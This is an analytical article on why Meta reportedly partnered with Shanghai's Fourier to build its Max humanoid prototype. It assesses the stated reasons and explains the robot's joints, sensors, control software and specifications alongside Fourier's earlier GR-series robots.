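# Why Meta chose Fourier of Shanghai to build its Max humanoid prototype

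## TechNode's explanation and the parts of a humanoid robot

Max is a humanoid robot, a machine with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs that can operate in spaces where people live and work. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, built it in 2026 with Fourier, a robotics company in Shanghai, in about three months. The companies built it as a prototype to test a design, not to sell it. The project became public on 31 October 2026 through The Information's article *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, which was based on accounts from people familiar with the initiative.

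Meta has a great deal of money and a large AI staff, yet it went to Shanghai for the robot's body. Neither company has published an explanation. Four days later, TechNode, an English-language news site about Chinese technology, published an outsider's account, *Why Meta Turned to China’s Fourier for Its Humanoid Robot* (Lucia, 2026), which gives several reasons. Judging them requires some knowledge of what is inside a humanoid robot.

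### Joints, hands and sensors

A robot's joint is moved by an actuator, which usually combines a motor, a gear reducer, sensors and a driver circuit in one housing. A small electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque, while a knee needs to turn slowly with high torque. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30 and multiplies the torque by 100, minus losses to friction. Many robot joints use harmonic reducers, in which a thin, flexible ring of teeth meshes with a rigid one and leaves almost no play. This matters in an arm, where one degree of play at the shoulder moves the hand by about a centimetre.

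Engineers count the independent movements of a robot's joints as degrees of freedom. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder has three. Putting a hand anywhere within reach, at any angle, takes six, three for position and three for orientation. A human arm has seven, and the extra one lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays still. The GR-3, a humanoid that Fourier launched in 2025, has 55. Nearly every degree of freedom requires another motor to mount, wire, cool and control, so the number roughly indicates how much engineering the body requires, but not how well the robot can use it.

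A dexterous hand has several fingers that move separately, so it must fit many movements into the space of a fist. Motors small enough to fit inside the hand are weak, while motors in the forearm need cables or rods to pull the fingers. In China, making hands is becoming a separate business. According to the newsletter China AI Dispatch, the robot maker Agibot has spun off its dexterous-hand unit, and the carmaker BYD has bought a stake in Paxini, which makes touch sensors.

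Contact with people brings a further difficulty. An ordinary factory arm goes to a commanded position and pushes about as hard as it must to get there. Force control means regulating how hard a joint pushes as well as where it moves, so that contact is gentle. In one common version the software makes the joint behave like a damped spring:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

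Suppose a person blocks an arm half a metre long, stopping it 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, the joint exerts a torque of 10 newton-metres, which produces a force of 20 newtons at the hand, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. With a stiffness of 20, the force falls to 4 newtons, about the weight of a tin of soup. It is hard to build a joint with friction low enough and sensors good enough to deliver the torque the formula gives.

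The remaining parts handle sensing and computing. Cameras and microphones capture images and sound, encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial sensor in the torso measures tilt and acceleration. Their signals go to an onboard computer, which in Max is Nvidia's Jetson Thor, made for robots.

### Where the body ends

People in the industry often call the machine the body and the AI that chooses its actions the brain. Lucia's account of Max has the heading "A Body for Meta's AI". Inside Meta, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth similarly presents humanoids as the physical embodiment of Muse, according to TMTPost's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*. Muse is the name of both Meta's family of AI models and the consumer AI agent that runs on them.

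The brain is typically a robot foundation model, a large AI model trained on varied data to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Some of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. Good joints will not make up for a poor model. Sandle (2026) writes in *Meta’s Max brings the ‘Rosie the Robot’ dream closer* that a robot that can fold laundry must also understand the home well enough not to trip over the laundry basket.

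Low-level motion control sits between the two and is hard to assign to either. In a typical design, the foundation model repeatedly produces a target, such as a hand position with the fingers closed. Faster software then converts the target into torques for every joint, often several hundred times a second. When a robot lifts a full pan, its centre of mass shifts forward, and the ankles, knees and hips have to correct before the next target arrives. Balance therefore belongs with the body if the division is based on speed. The software also depends on the exact masses and frictions of the joints, which the hardware maker knows best. But many developers now produce their balance controllers by training a neural network in simulation, which closely resembles work on the brain.

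Hands have the same problem. Deciding where to put the fingers on a cup requires vision and knowledge of cups. Tightening the grip when the cup starts to slip is a reflex that relies on touch sensors and has to happen within a fraction of a second.

Max's "body" could mean its hardware alone or also include the software that controls its movement. TMTPost reports that the robot has a separate motion-control software platform but doesn't name the company that wrote it. If Fourier wrote it, Meta received a robot that could already stand and move on command, and had to connect its own models to it. Fourier's contribution was closer to hardware alone if Meta wrote the software. Fourier would be valuable for different reasons in each case.

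The computer inside Max is an American company's product, so the robot does not divide neatly into a Chinese body and an American brain. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, finds that the whole Chinese humanoid sector depends on Nvidia's chips and software, even as the sector rapidly moves the rest of its hardware supply to Chinese makers.

### Five reasons, and what they rest on

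Lucia's reasons are scattered over several paragraphs. Separated out, there are five.

1. Fourier had a hardware platform ready: a tested set of joints, frame, electronics and low-level software from which engineers can derive new robots. It had been working on humanoids since 2019.
2. Its engineers could adapt that platform quickly. Li-Chen Miller, Meta's vice president of product for robotics, spent nearly two months at the Shanghai factory during the work.
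3. Fourier had access to a mature supply chain. Meta itself has said that the industry struggles to source some components within the United States.
4. Fourier had experience of interaction between people and robots, having started with rehabilitation machines for hospitals. Meta wanted Max to recognise voices from five metres and gestures from three, to keep eye contact, and to show when it was listening or unsure.
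5. Fourier had ties to Nvidia's robotics programme. In 2024 Nvidia named it among the humanoid developers working with Project GR00T, its effort to build foundation models for robots, and researchers later had Fourier's GR-1 robot handle household objects.

Nearly everything about Max in this account originated with The Information. The rest comes from Fourier's public record, including a Shanghai government page, an Nvidia announcement and an investor's notice about a funding round. Reuters could not immediately verify The Information's story, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026). Meta confirmed the cooperation, but only as research and experiment, according to PCWPlus' *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026). Fourier's founder, Gu Jie, told the Chinese business outlet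 Yicai that it was not convenient to reply for now, according to Eastmoney's *Meta与中国企业合作开发人形机器人？* (2026). The project clearly exists, but the details come from unnamed people and the reasons are Lucia's inference.

Lucia hedges only part of that inference. The collaboration "may suggest" that Fourier brought a platform, quick engineers and a supply chain, and speed and supply chains "may have mattered too". But Lucia states without qualification that Fourier's capabilities "closely matched" what Meta wanted and that its wider ecosystem, meaning the link to Nvidia, "also helped". This seems the wrong way round, because the supply-chain reason is the one supported by a statement from Meta, while Lucia offers no evidence that anyone at Meta gave weight to Fourier's place on an Nvidia list.

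The first two reasons also have a timing problem. Because a custom humanoid appeared in about three months, Lucia infers that Fourier must have had a platform and people who could rework it fast. That is sensible, but it doesn't by itself explain Meta's choice, because Meta picked its partner before anyone knew how long the job would take. Speed can only have been a reason if Meta expected it. Perhaps Meta did, since Fourier had several earlier humanoids to show, but the three-month turnaround doesn't prove it.

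Lucia also lists Fourier's investors, among them SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which led a 400 million yuan round in 2022. More money followed, most recently 300 million yuan in August 2025, according to *Fourier*, a company profile by the investor research firm Sacra. Such funding makes a supplier more likely to survive long enough to finish a second prototype, but it does little to distinguish Fourier in a sector that has attracted so much capital.

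### Why a Chinese company, and why this one

Lucia's title combines the question of why Meta went to China with the question of why it picked Fourier once there. Meta could have had good reasons for either choice and only weak ones for the other.

The supply chain is the main reason for choosing a Chinese company. Humanoids and electric vehicles share batteries, sensors, actuators, magnets and control systems, and Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China’s Humanoid Robotics Moment* counts this overlap among the main reasons for the early success of Chinese humanoids. Avoiding those suppliers is hard even for companies that want to. Mike Xia runs the robotics company Anvil, whose business plan is to develop alternative suppliers in Taiwan, Korea and Japan. Even so, in Sacra's *Anvil China Plus One Strategy*, he calls some dependence on China "basically impossible to avoid" at present.

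A Chinese analyst adds cost to Lucia's five reasons. Liu and Tao (2026), in *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. Chen considers hardware manufacturing a relative weakness of Meta's and says that finished Chinese robots cost a fraction of comparable American ones, but gives no figures. If the reports are accurate, Fourier's readiness and low costs would, on this view, explain why Meta preferred it to American companies. Cost is an odd reason for a single research machine, since a company of Meta's size would surely pay extra to save a few months. It makes more sense if Meta is planning a later product, and TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026) describes the prototypes as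 groundwork for a consumer robot, with no launch date.

But a company that needs Chinese parts doesn't necessarily need a Chinese partner. China AI Dispatch distinguishes "body companies", which assemble whole robots, from the component companies that supply them, and a foreign firm can in principle buy from component companies and assemble the robot itself. Meta seems to be building some direct access to suppliers. Liu and Tao found that it advertised for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai in September 2026 and for a product design engineer in Shenzhen in October. The main advantage of a local body company is that it saves time. Its engineers already know which reducer fits which motor, and they can replace a failed part from a nearby supplier without waiting for a shipment across the Pacific. So the third reason explains the choice of a Chinese company only in combination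 with the second.

The choice also makes more sense because Meta wanted engineering more than a robot with finished skills. Tech Buzz China's *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready* (2026), based on company visits that April, found that the robots were still limited in what they could do but that the industrial system around them was growing fast. Those limits would be a reason for a household buyer to wait, but they matter less to a company that plans to supply its own AI.

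None of this explains why Meta chose Fourier over its Chinese rivals, which use the same suppliers. Several of them also have platforms and engineers. Size doesn't explain the choice either, since the research firm Omdia ranked Fourier sixth in the world by humanoid shipments in 2025. Unitree, another Chinese maker, also has a connection to Nvidia. In June 2026 it announced the H2 Plus, a reference design for Nvidia's GR00T platform.

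The remaining reason, Fourier's experience with people, is the most distinctive of the five, but it fits Meta's needs less well than "closely matched" implies. A company that spends years building exoskeletons and hospital training machines learns force control, the skill of pushing on a human limb without hurting it. Most of the abilities Meta wants are different. To hear a voice from five metres or read a gesture from three, a robot needs microphones, cameras and AI models, and Meta has plenty of experience with AI models. Fourier's newer GR-3, which it built around sight, sound and touch, is probably a better credential.

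Fourier publishes software tools and robot models for its small N1 humanoid but keeps its actuators and its main GR platform closed, according to Sacra's *Fourier's asymmetric open-source strategy*. A laboratory can buy a Fourier robot and program it, but anyone who wants to change the joints has to work with Fourier. This may be why a Meta vice president spent weeks in a factory instead of placing an order.

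Hintze observes in *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine* that Meta avoids designing essential hardware itself but becomes somewhat dependent on a Chinese company in an area that touches on security. American worries about data leaks and remote access apply to any Chinese partner. The US Federal Communications Commission acts on such worries through its Covered List, which bars equipment from new approvals on national security grounds. Meta accepted that risk when it chose a Chinese partner, and choosing Fourier over a Chinese rival did little to reduce it.

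## Max: what the two companies built in three months

Max is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs about 48 kilograms, close to the build of a thirteen-year-old. Its face is a screen that imitates human expressions. It has two speakers in its chest, and its five-fingered hands can grasp small bottles and toys. These details appear in 快科技's *Meta与中企傅利叶合作开发机器人 官方回应* (2026), an item on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, and come from unnamed people who talked to The Information.

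Fourier's GR-3 is much bigger than Max. EconoTimes' *The Information Reports Meta Built a Humanoid Prototype With Fourier* (2026) gives its height as 165 centimetres and its weight as 71 kilograms, both from Fourier's product page. For a machine meant to work near people, the difference in weight probably matters more than the difference in height. The energy of a falling robot depends on its weight and on how far its centre of mass drops. If the centre of mass sits halfway up the body, Max would hit the floor with about 350 joules and a GR-3 with about 570. Either robot could hurt someone it fell on, but Max would land with almost 40% less energy.

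### The onboard computer

Nvidia's Jetson Thor is a computer small enough to hold in one hand. It has a general-purpose processor and a graphics processor that share the same memory. The graphics processor does most of the AI work, because a neural network consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time. The larger version of Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 130 watts, about as much as a powerful laptop. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so Thor can hold several models at once. One might turn speech into text while another finds people in the camera images and a robot foundation model chooses the next movement.

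Max has to compute its balance on board, on Thor or on smaller processors near the joints, because a network connection can stall. A standing humanoid behaves like a broom balanced on a palm. With the centre of mass 75 centimetres above the floor, an uncorrected lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second, so a one-second stall could make the robot fall. A delay of a second matters less in conversation, so Max could send a spoken question to a large Muse model in one of Meta's data centres. How Meta divided the work between the robot and its servers is unknown.

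Nvidia sells Thor to robot makers generally, so its presence in Max gives no reason to prefer Fourier to anyone else.

### What Meta wanted the robot to do

Lucia cites four requirements from The Information, all about dealing with people. The robot must recognise voices from five metres, read gestures from three, keep eye contact, and show when it is listening or unsure.

Speech is hard for a microphone to pick up from five metres away. The sound that travels straight from a person's mouth loses about 14 decibels between one metre and five, so ordinary speech drops from around 60 decibels to around 46, not far above the hum of a refrigerator. Echoes from the walls blur it further, and the robot's cooling fans and motors add noise very close to the microphones. Engineers usually deal with this by using several microphones. Speech reaches each one at a slightly different moment, so software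 shifts the recordings until the speech lines up, then adds them together. Noise from other directions lines up badly and partly cancels out. With four microphones and unrelated noise in each, this raises speech relative to noise by 6 decibels, about as much as halving the distance to the person speaking. Max's own voice has to be removed separately. The software has the audio signal sent to the chest speakers, so it can estimate the sound that reaches the microphones and subtract it.

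"Recognise voices" is also ambiguous. It could mean understanding words or telling family members apart by voice. Telling them apart requires a stored sample of each voice and gets less reliable as the sound gets worse.

How well the robot can recognise gestures is limited by how much detail its cameras capture. At three metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across sees a strip six metres wide, so each pixel covers about 3 millimetres and a finger is about five pixels wide. That is enough to tell a pointing finger from an open hand. With 640 pixels across, the finger is less than two pixels wide and tends to vanish into the background. The software also has to follow the hand over time, since a single picture can't capture a wave, and ignore people who are scratching their heads or talking with their hands to someone else.

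Eye contact involves the screen, the cameras and the neck. Many times a second, the software finds a person's eyes in the camera image, calculates their direction and aims the robot's gaze there. Eyes drawn on a flat screen seem to follow everyone in the room, like those of a painted portrait, so two people standing side by side may both think the robot is looking at them. Turning the whole head helps, but the neck has to be quick, because someone walking past at one metre a second, two metres from the robot, moves through almost 30 degrees of its view each second.

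Showing that the robot is listening depends mostly on timing. People in conversation usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, and a large AI model often needs longer than that to answer. The face can fill the gap by changing expression as soon as the microphones pick up speech, before the software has interpreted it. Showing uncertainty is harder, because the software has to detect when a puzzled face is appropriate. Speech recognisers can score how likely a transcript is to be right, and designers can choose a score below which the robot looks unsure. If that threshold is too high, the robot will look puzzled too often, and if it is too low, the robot will act on misheard requests without showing any doubt.

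Of the four requirements, only eye contact involves the joints, and only those in the neck. A wheeled robot with a screen for a head could meet all four. Meta presumably had other requirements, about walking and lifting, that have not become public. There are also no reported measurements of how close Max came to the four targets.

The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores*, presents chores as something Max can already do. TechNode describes household tasks as the aim of Meta's wider robotics effort, and the only handling skill it credits to Max is picking up small objects. Even clearing a table, one of the simpler chores, requires many successful grasps in a row. A robot that grasps an object successfully 95% of the time would clear ten objects without a failure only about 60% of the time.

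### An adaptation of Fourier's robots

The two companies started from the hardware and know-how of Fourier's first three generations of humanoids, according to 快科技. They changed the body's proportions, the head's structure, the display and the cameras, and added mechanical hands and shoes. Hands were probably not new to Fourier's humanoids, since its GR-1 had already handled household objects for researchers, so the ones on Max are presumably a new design.

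Most of these changes follow from what Meta asked for. A robot that must keep eye contact and read gestures needs a suitable head, screen and set of cameras. Smaller proportions make sense in a home. The reason for the shoes is less obvious, but a soft sole would grip better, make less noise and do less damage to the floor than a bare metal or plastic foot.

Actuators, battery and control electronics do not appear among the reported changes. If the companies kept Fourier's existing ones, they avoided some of the slowest work in building a humanoid, because a new actuator has to go through design, manufacture and endurance testing before anyone can trust it to hold up a robot. A short list in a news story can't settle this, though, and Max's weight suggests that something more did change. If a GR-3 shrank evenly to 1.5 metres, its weight would fall with the cube of its height:

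71 kg × (150 ÷ 165)³ ≈ 53 kg

Max is about 5 kilograms lighter than that. Shortening only the limbs between existing joints saves much less weight than the formula implies, because the motors, reducers and battery weigh as much as before. So Max probably has fewer or smaller joints than a GR-3, or a smaller battery, or is based more on one of Fourier's other robots. EconoTimes notes that The Information did not identify Max as a GR-3.

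Changing the proportions also means retuning or retraining the balance controller, which depends on the length and mass of each limb. Making a robot smaller is easier than making it bigger, because a shorter, lighter arm needs less torque to hold up, so actuators sized for a larger robot have strength to spare.

Max was therefore a partly new design built on an existing robot, much as carmakers put a new body and dashboard on an existing chassis. If Meta had bought a finished robot, it would have received Fourier's own head and Fourier's idea of how a robot should look at people. The joints alone would probably have taken the whole three months if Meta had started from nothing.

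The account of the changes supports Lucia's point about a ready platform better than the three-month figure does, because it explicitly describes Fourier's earlier robots as the starting point. However, it apparently comes from the same unnamed people.

### From the factory to Max 2

Only some of the dates are public.

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Around late May or early June | Work on Max begins | Inferred from "about three months" |
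| During the work, exact dates unknown | Li-Chen Miller spends nearly two months at Fourier's Shanghai factory | The Information's sources |
| Late August | Meta shows Max to employees at an internal robotics summit | The Information's sources |
| September | The companies begin Max 2 | The Information's sources |
| 31 October | The Information publishes its article | Published |
| 2 November | Fourier's founder declines to comment | Statement to Yicai |

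The start date is right only if the companies finished Max just before the summit. If they finished some weeks earlier, work began in the spring. It is also unclear what the three months cover. If they run from the first meeting and include agreeing on requirements and ordering parts, the project was very fast. Taking three months to get from a finished design to a robot that could stand up would be less remarkable.

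Miller's stay took up perhaps two-thirds of the time. A vice president of product in the factory can decide on the spot how large the head should be or which feature to drop when a part doesn't fit. Shanghai is 15 hours ahead of California in summer, so a question that comes up in the Shanghai morning reaches Meta's headquarters in the evening and may delay the work by a day. Liu and Tao write that Meta's robotics team also travelled to China to work with Fourier. At least part of the speed must have come from Meta's willingness to send people with authority, which could have helped any other Chinese partner too.

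The plans for Max 2 suggest what Max lacked. TMTPost lists a redesigned torso, hands that can handle objects more precisely, a projector, and extra sensors so that the robot can go up and down stairs. The hand improvements suggest that picking up a toy was near the limit of what Max's hands could do well. The projector would let the robot show a recipe or a video call on a wall, where several people could see it, instead of on a face-sized screen.

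To use stairs, a robot has to locate the edge of each step to within a centimetre or two, but its feet may be out of view of the cameras in its head, especially if it is carrying a basket of laundry. Sensors lower on the body would help, but they would not be enough, because the legs must also lift the robot's whole weight on one foot at a time while the software keeps it balanced. The new sensors imply that Max could not manage stairs reliably, if at all.

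The torso is the most informative item. In most humanoids it holds the battery and main computer, and the arms, legs and neck attach to it, so changing it affects the balance of the entire machine. The changes reported for Max were mostly in the head, hands and feet, so Max 2 seems to move further from Fourier's existing robots. A second project also means that Meta was satisfied enough to continue. By then it had first-hand knowledge of how Fourier worked, which it did not have when it chose the company for Max.

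### What each company said

Meta's public position consists of a few remarks by a spokesperson to The Information. The spokesperson said that Meta, like the rest of the industry, needs components that are not easy to get in the United States. The spokesperson also said that the work with Fourier is mainly for internal research and experiments, and that Meta currently has no plan to sell the prototypes. 快科技 reports both remarks in Chinese, with a headline that presents the first as a complaint that buying parts in America is too hard.

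The remark about parts is the closest thing to an official reason for choosing Fourier, but it is a weak one. Every American robot maker has the same difficulty, and the remark contains nothing specific to Fourier.

The remark about sales covers only these prototypes, at present. It doesn't conflict with what people familiar with the project told The Information, as TMTPost reports, which is that the eventual goal is a consumer product with no launch date.

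Fourier has said even less. Eastmoney reported on 2 November that Gu Jie had refused to comment. The company's only other statement came the same day, when it told the Global Times that it would share any further updates through official channels, according to Liu and Tao, who add that Fourier has not formally confirmed the collaboration. Gu did not deny it either. A supplier with a confidentiality agreement would probably respond in much the same way, but so might a company that preferred to let its customer speak first.

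Outlets disagree about whether Meta has confirmed the project. PCWPlus writes that it has, while 凤凰网's *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026), a brief news item, states that Meta has not publicly confirmed it. They disagree mainly because Meta issued no press release and its remarks appeared in a subscribers-only article. An outlet that knew of those remarks could reasonably call them a confirmation, because they described the purpose of Meta's work with Fourier.

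Reuters said in a report carried by AsiaOne that it could not immediately verify the story, which means only that its reporters had not confirmed it themselves when they published. EconoTimes wrote on the first day that The Information had given no details of the robot's design or development schedule. Other outlets reported details of both, so EconoTimes was probably working from the short Reuters version.

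Meta has confirmed the cooperation and its purpose, but not the weight, the three-month timeline, the requirements or the plans for Max 2. Those details still depend on The Information's sources.

### Who paid, who owns it and how well it works

*傅利叶融资困局* (2026), a 凤凰网 article about Fourier's funding difficulties, gives the only account of the project's finances. Several unnamed people in the industry told its reporter that the term "joint development" was misleading. They said Fourier acted as an original design manufacturer, a company that designs and makes a product for another company to use as its own. By their account, Fourier supplied a few sample machines to Meta, and a few to Amazon's cloud division AWS under the same kind of arrangement. It covered part of the cost itself to win famous customers, and could expect little steady income from the work.

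Fourier would have had a motive. A person close to the company told 凤凰网 that it was under considerable financial pressure and had cut some research staff. It has also been preparing for a stock-market listing, and Meta's name would look good in its prospectus, which it has not yet filed. Rivals such as Unitree have already listed.

If the account is right, Fourier may have been willing to accept terms that a busier or richer company would have refused, which is a reason Lucia leaves out. An eager supplier puts its best engineers on the project and lets a customer's vice president work in its factory for two months. That could matter more to Meta than low cost, which would make little difference on a single prototype.

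There is reason for caution, because the sources are anonymous and people in a crowded industry may want to belittle a competitor's success. They also said the deal was not a long-term joint development project, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's stay and the start of Max 2. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a contract for a few samples can involve close joint work, and a series of such contracts can last for years without a long-term commitment.

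The exact number of units is not public, but "a few" fits both the anonymous account and Meta's description of the project as research. The number matters even for research, because a team with five robots can keep collecting data while it repairs a broken finger on one of them.

It is not known who owns the design, which affects how dependent Meta has become on Fourier. An original design manufacturer often keeps the rights to its underlying design, and the customer may own only the parts it specified. Under those terms, Meta could take the robot's head, screen and software to another manufacturer but would have to replace the joints and frame. If the contract gave Meta the whole design, Meta could later replace Fourier, perhaps with help from the supplier engineer it has been trying to hire in Shanghai.

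The public evidence of how well Max works comes from a summit that Meta organised, where its employees saw the robot make facial expressions and grasp objects. No outlet has reported how often it dropped things, how far it walked, or how long its battery lasted. It is also unclear whether the robot chose its own movements or a person controlled it remotely. A remotely controlled demonstration would still be a fair test of Fourier's hardware, but Meta's staff would learn very little about the AI from it.

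## Fourier's robots before Max

Gu Jie founded Fourier in Shanghai in 2015 to build rehabilitation robots, which help patients relearn movements after a stroke or an injury. According to Oitzman (2023), in *Fourier Intelligence launches production version of GR-1 humanoid robot*, the company, then called Fourier Intelligence, had been making exoskeletons and other rehabilitation devices since 2017. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that straps to a person's limbs and moves with them. According to Sacra, the MetaMotus Galileo, one of Fourier's more elaborate hospital machines, has a floor that shifts and tilts in any direction, plates that measure how hard the feet press, wireless muscle sensors and a half-circle screen. Building such a machine teaches a company a lot about how people keep their balance, although the machine itself does not need to balance.

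Gu said Fourier moved into humanoids because they need motors that are both powerful and light, which the company could develop itself. According to Lucia, an early prototype first stood and walked untethered in 2022, three years into the project. GR-1, the first full-size model, followed in 2023. Its body has 32 actuators that Fourier designed itself and calls FSA.

GR-2 came out in September 2024 with a second generation of these actuators. Fourier's product brochure, *GR-2*, lists a peak torque of 436 newton-metres at the hip, compared with 230 for the strongest joint in GR-1. Each actuator has two encoders. In such designs, one usually measures the motor's angle and the other the joint's angle after the reducer. Because the reducer twists slightly under load, the difference between the two readings also gives a rough estimate of torque. Fourier advertises the two encoders only as a way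 to control position more accurately.

In 2025 Fourier released two robots for different uses. N1, released in April, is a small open-source robot whose published tools save laboratories much of the work of getting a humanoid to run. GR-3, launched in August, is a "Care-bot" with foam padding and car upholstery over its frame. Fourier's launch statement, *Meet GR-3* (2025), presents it as a companion for people in public settings, and also for use in hospitals and eventually private homes. In January 2026 Fourier showed GR-3 at the CES electronics fair in Las Vegas, its first full showcase abroad, according to Gasgoo's *CES 2026* (2026). People from Meta could easily have seen it there, though no account of Max mentions a meeting.

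At a Shanghai trade show in July 2026, Fourier showed two new robots that are not walking humanoids. GR Nano is a desktop companion with large animated eyes. It reacts to touch and gradually adapts to its owner's way of talking, but it cannot carry anything (快科技, *桌面猫猫头机器人GR Nano亮相*, 2026). GRW has two arms on a wheeled base and weighs about 160 kilograms (Du and Li, *Wheeled Dual-arm Robot Adapts to Diverse Tasks*, 2026). Fourier was therefore bringing out two other products midway through its roughly three months of work on Max. Since it had reportedly cut research staff, this overlap is easier to explain if Max needed little new engineering.

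### How a rehabilitation machine gives way

A rehabilitation machine has to yield to a patient's limb, and its gears get in the way. The effort of turning a motor from outside, through a reducer, grows with the square of the gear ratio. The rotor of a small motor might have an inertia of 0.00001 kg·m². Behind a 100-to-1 reducer, this becomes:

0.00001 × 100² = 0.1 kg·m²

That is more than the inertia of an adult's forearm and hand about the elbow, which is around 0.07. A patient who pushed against the unpowered device would feel as if they were moving a second forearm, plus the friction of the gears, so software has to cancel out both.

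Suppose a stroke patient is practising bending an elbow, with the forearm in a padded cuff. Designs vary, but a typical controller goes through these steps, often about a thousand times a second:

1. It reads the joint's angle from an encoder and the patient's push from a force sensor between the cuff and the machine.
2. It cancels the weight of the limb. The forearm and hand of a 70-kilogram person weigh about 1.5 kilograms and need about 2.5 newton-metres at the elbow to stay level. The motor can supply all of this for a weak patient, and a therapist can reduce the share as the patient gets stronger.
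3. It compares the patient's movement with the planned one. Within a margin of a few degrees it gives no further help, because the patient should do the work. Outside the margin it acts like a soft spring. With a stiffness of 10 newton-metres per radian, a patient 0.2 radians (11 degrees) beyond the margin gets 2 newton-metres of help.
4. It converts the result into a motor command. With low-friction gears it can command the torque directly. With stiff gears it works the other way round: the software calculates how a light, imaginary arm would move under the patient's push, and the motor makes the real arm follow. If the imaginary arm has a drag of 20 newtons for every metre per second, a push of 5 newtons moves it at 0.25 metres a second, however heavy the real gears are.
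5. It checks for danger. After a stroke, a muscle can clench without warning. The measured force then jumps while the arm slows down, and the controller must soften or back away within a fraction of a second instead of forcing the limb along the plan.

Commands must arrive quickly because a late one makes the cuff push against where the limb was a moment ago. The limb pushes back, the next command overcorrects, and the cuff starts to shake.

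### What carries over to a home

The actuators carry over most directly, as does the principle that software should almost never use a joint's full strength. Fourier's manual *About GR-3* lists a torque limit of 42.9 newton-metres for the elbow. With the hand 35 centimetres from the joint, the robot could push with about 120 newtons, the weight of a 12-kilogram suitcase. That is far too much for an arm that brushes against a child. A controller from a rehabilitation machine would let the arm give way instead, and the same software helps when a person takes a cup from the robot's hand or tugs its arm to get its attention.

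A rehabilitation machine touches one person at a known place, the cuff, where its designers put a force sensor. In a home, someone can bump into the robot's back while it is looking the other way. GR-3 has 31 pressure sensors on its head and torso to detect this kind of contact. It would have to infer a touch on the arm from its joints, which is harder.

Balance carries over even less. A hospital machine usually stands on a heavy base, and a patient in an exoskeleton often leans on crutches or hangs in a harness. Giving way costs such a machine nothing. Now suppose someone pushes a robot of Max's weight backwards with 50 newtons, a firm nudge, at a height of 1.2 metres. The point under the feet where the robot's weight presses on the floor moves back by:

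(50 × 1.2) ÷ (48 × 9.81) ≈ 0.13 m

This is roughly the distance from the middle of the foot to the heel, so the robot must lean into the push or take a step. Soft ankles would make it fall sooner. A humanoid that is gentle with people therefore needs compliant arms, firm and quick legs, and software that coordinates them. Fourier developed this ability separately, partly by training GR-2 in Nvidia's simulation software. Nvidia's *Spotlight*, an article written with Fourier's researchers, describes this training.

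Grasping is also mostly new to Fourier. In its rehabilitation robots, a cuff holds the patient's arm from the start of the session, so the machine never has to find a limb, choose where to put its fingers or detect slipping. Applying gentle force helps once a robot has hold of a glass, but most of the difficulty is in getting hold of it.

For balance and grasping, then, Fourier's seven years of work on humanoids count for more than its hospital years.

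### Max beside the full-size models

The bodies of Fourier's three full-size humanoids are more alike than they appear from the headline figures. The GR-1 figures come from Fourier's data sheet, *傅利叶通用人形机器人GR-1技术参数*, and a company brochure. The GR-2 figures come from that robot's brochure, and the GR-3 figures come from Fourier's manual, *Robot Overview*, and the launch statement. TMTPost and others reported Max's size.

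| | GR-1 (2023) | GR-2 (2024) | GR-3 (2025) | Max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 165 cm | 175 cm | 165 cm | About 150 cm |
| Weight | 55 or 60 kg, by version | 63 kg | 71 kg | About 48 kg |
| Degrees of freedom, without hands | 32 | 29 | 31 | Not public |
| Degrees of freedom, with hands | 44 or 54, by hand type | Up to 53 | Up to 55 | Not public |
| Hands | Grippers, or hands with 6 or 11 degrees of freedom each | 6 or 12 degrees of freedom each | 6 or 12 degrees of freedom each | Five fingers; grasp small objects |
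| Main sensors | Depth cameras, inertial sensor; ring microphone on some versions | Stereo camera, inertial sensor, six touch-sensor arrays | Camera, four microphones, 31 pressure sensors, inertial sensor | Cameras; full list not public |

Published counts of GR-1's degrees of freedom range from 34 to 54, mainly because Fourier sold it with different hands. Oitzman's figure of 40, from the end of 2023, matches none of the later versions. Without hands, GR-3 has one joint fewer than GR-1. The standard GR-3 has 43 degrees of freedom, but most descriptions give 55, which requires the optional 12-joint hands.

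Max is closest in size to GR-1, which is 15 centimetres taller and, in its lighter versions, 7 kilograms heavier. If GR-1 shrank evenly to Max's height, it would weigh about 41 kilograms. If its limbs became shorter but its motors and battery stayed the same, it would weigh only a little less than 55. Max's 48 kilograms falls between the two, which is consistent with a shortened GR-1, though this inference rests only on height and weight.

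However, the same method gives a range of 40 to 63 kilograms for GR-2, which also includes Max's weight. GR-3 fits less well, but part of its weight is padding that Meta may not have wanted, and part is its battery, which stores about twice as much energy as GR-1's. Max could well be the size of a GR-1 but have the internal parts of a GR-3, since an engineer starting in 2026 would be unlikely to choose a 2023 robot's joints over newer ones just because the new robot was to be small.

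Fourier's brochure *GR-3* (2025) lists Nvidia's Jetson Thor as an optional computer for the robot. If Fourier had already worked out how to mount, power and cool a Thor in a GR-3, it had less to do in the three months. The brochure also describes a second version, the GR-3C, with a hard shell and a ring-shaped display in its head that can show expressions. Fourier had therefore tried using a display as a face before Max, though Max's screen is a change of design.

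### GR-3 and Meta's four requirements

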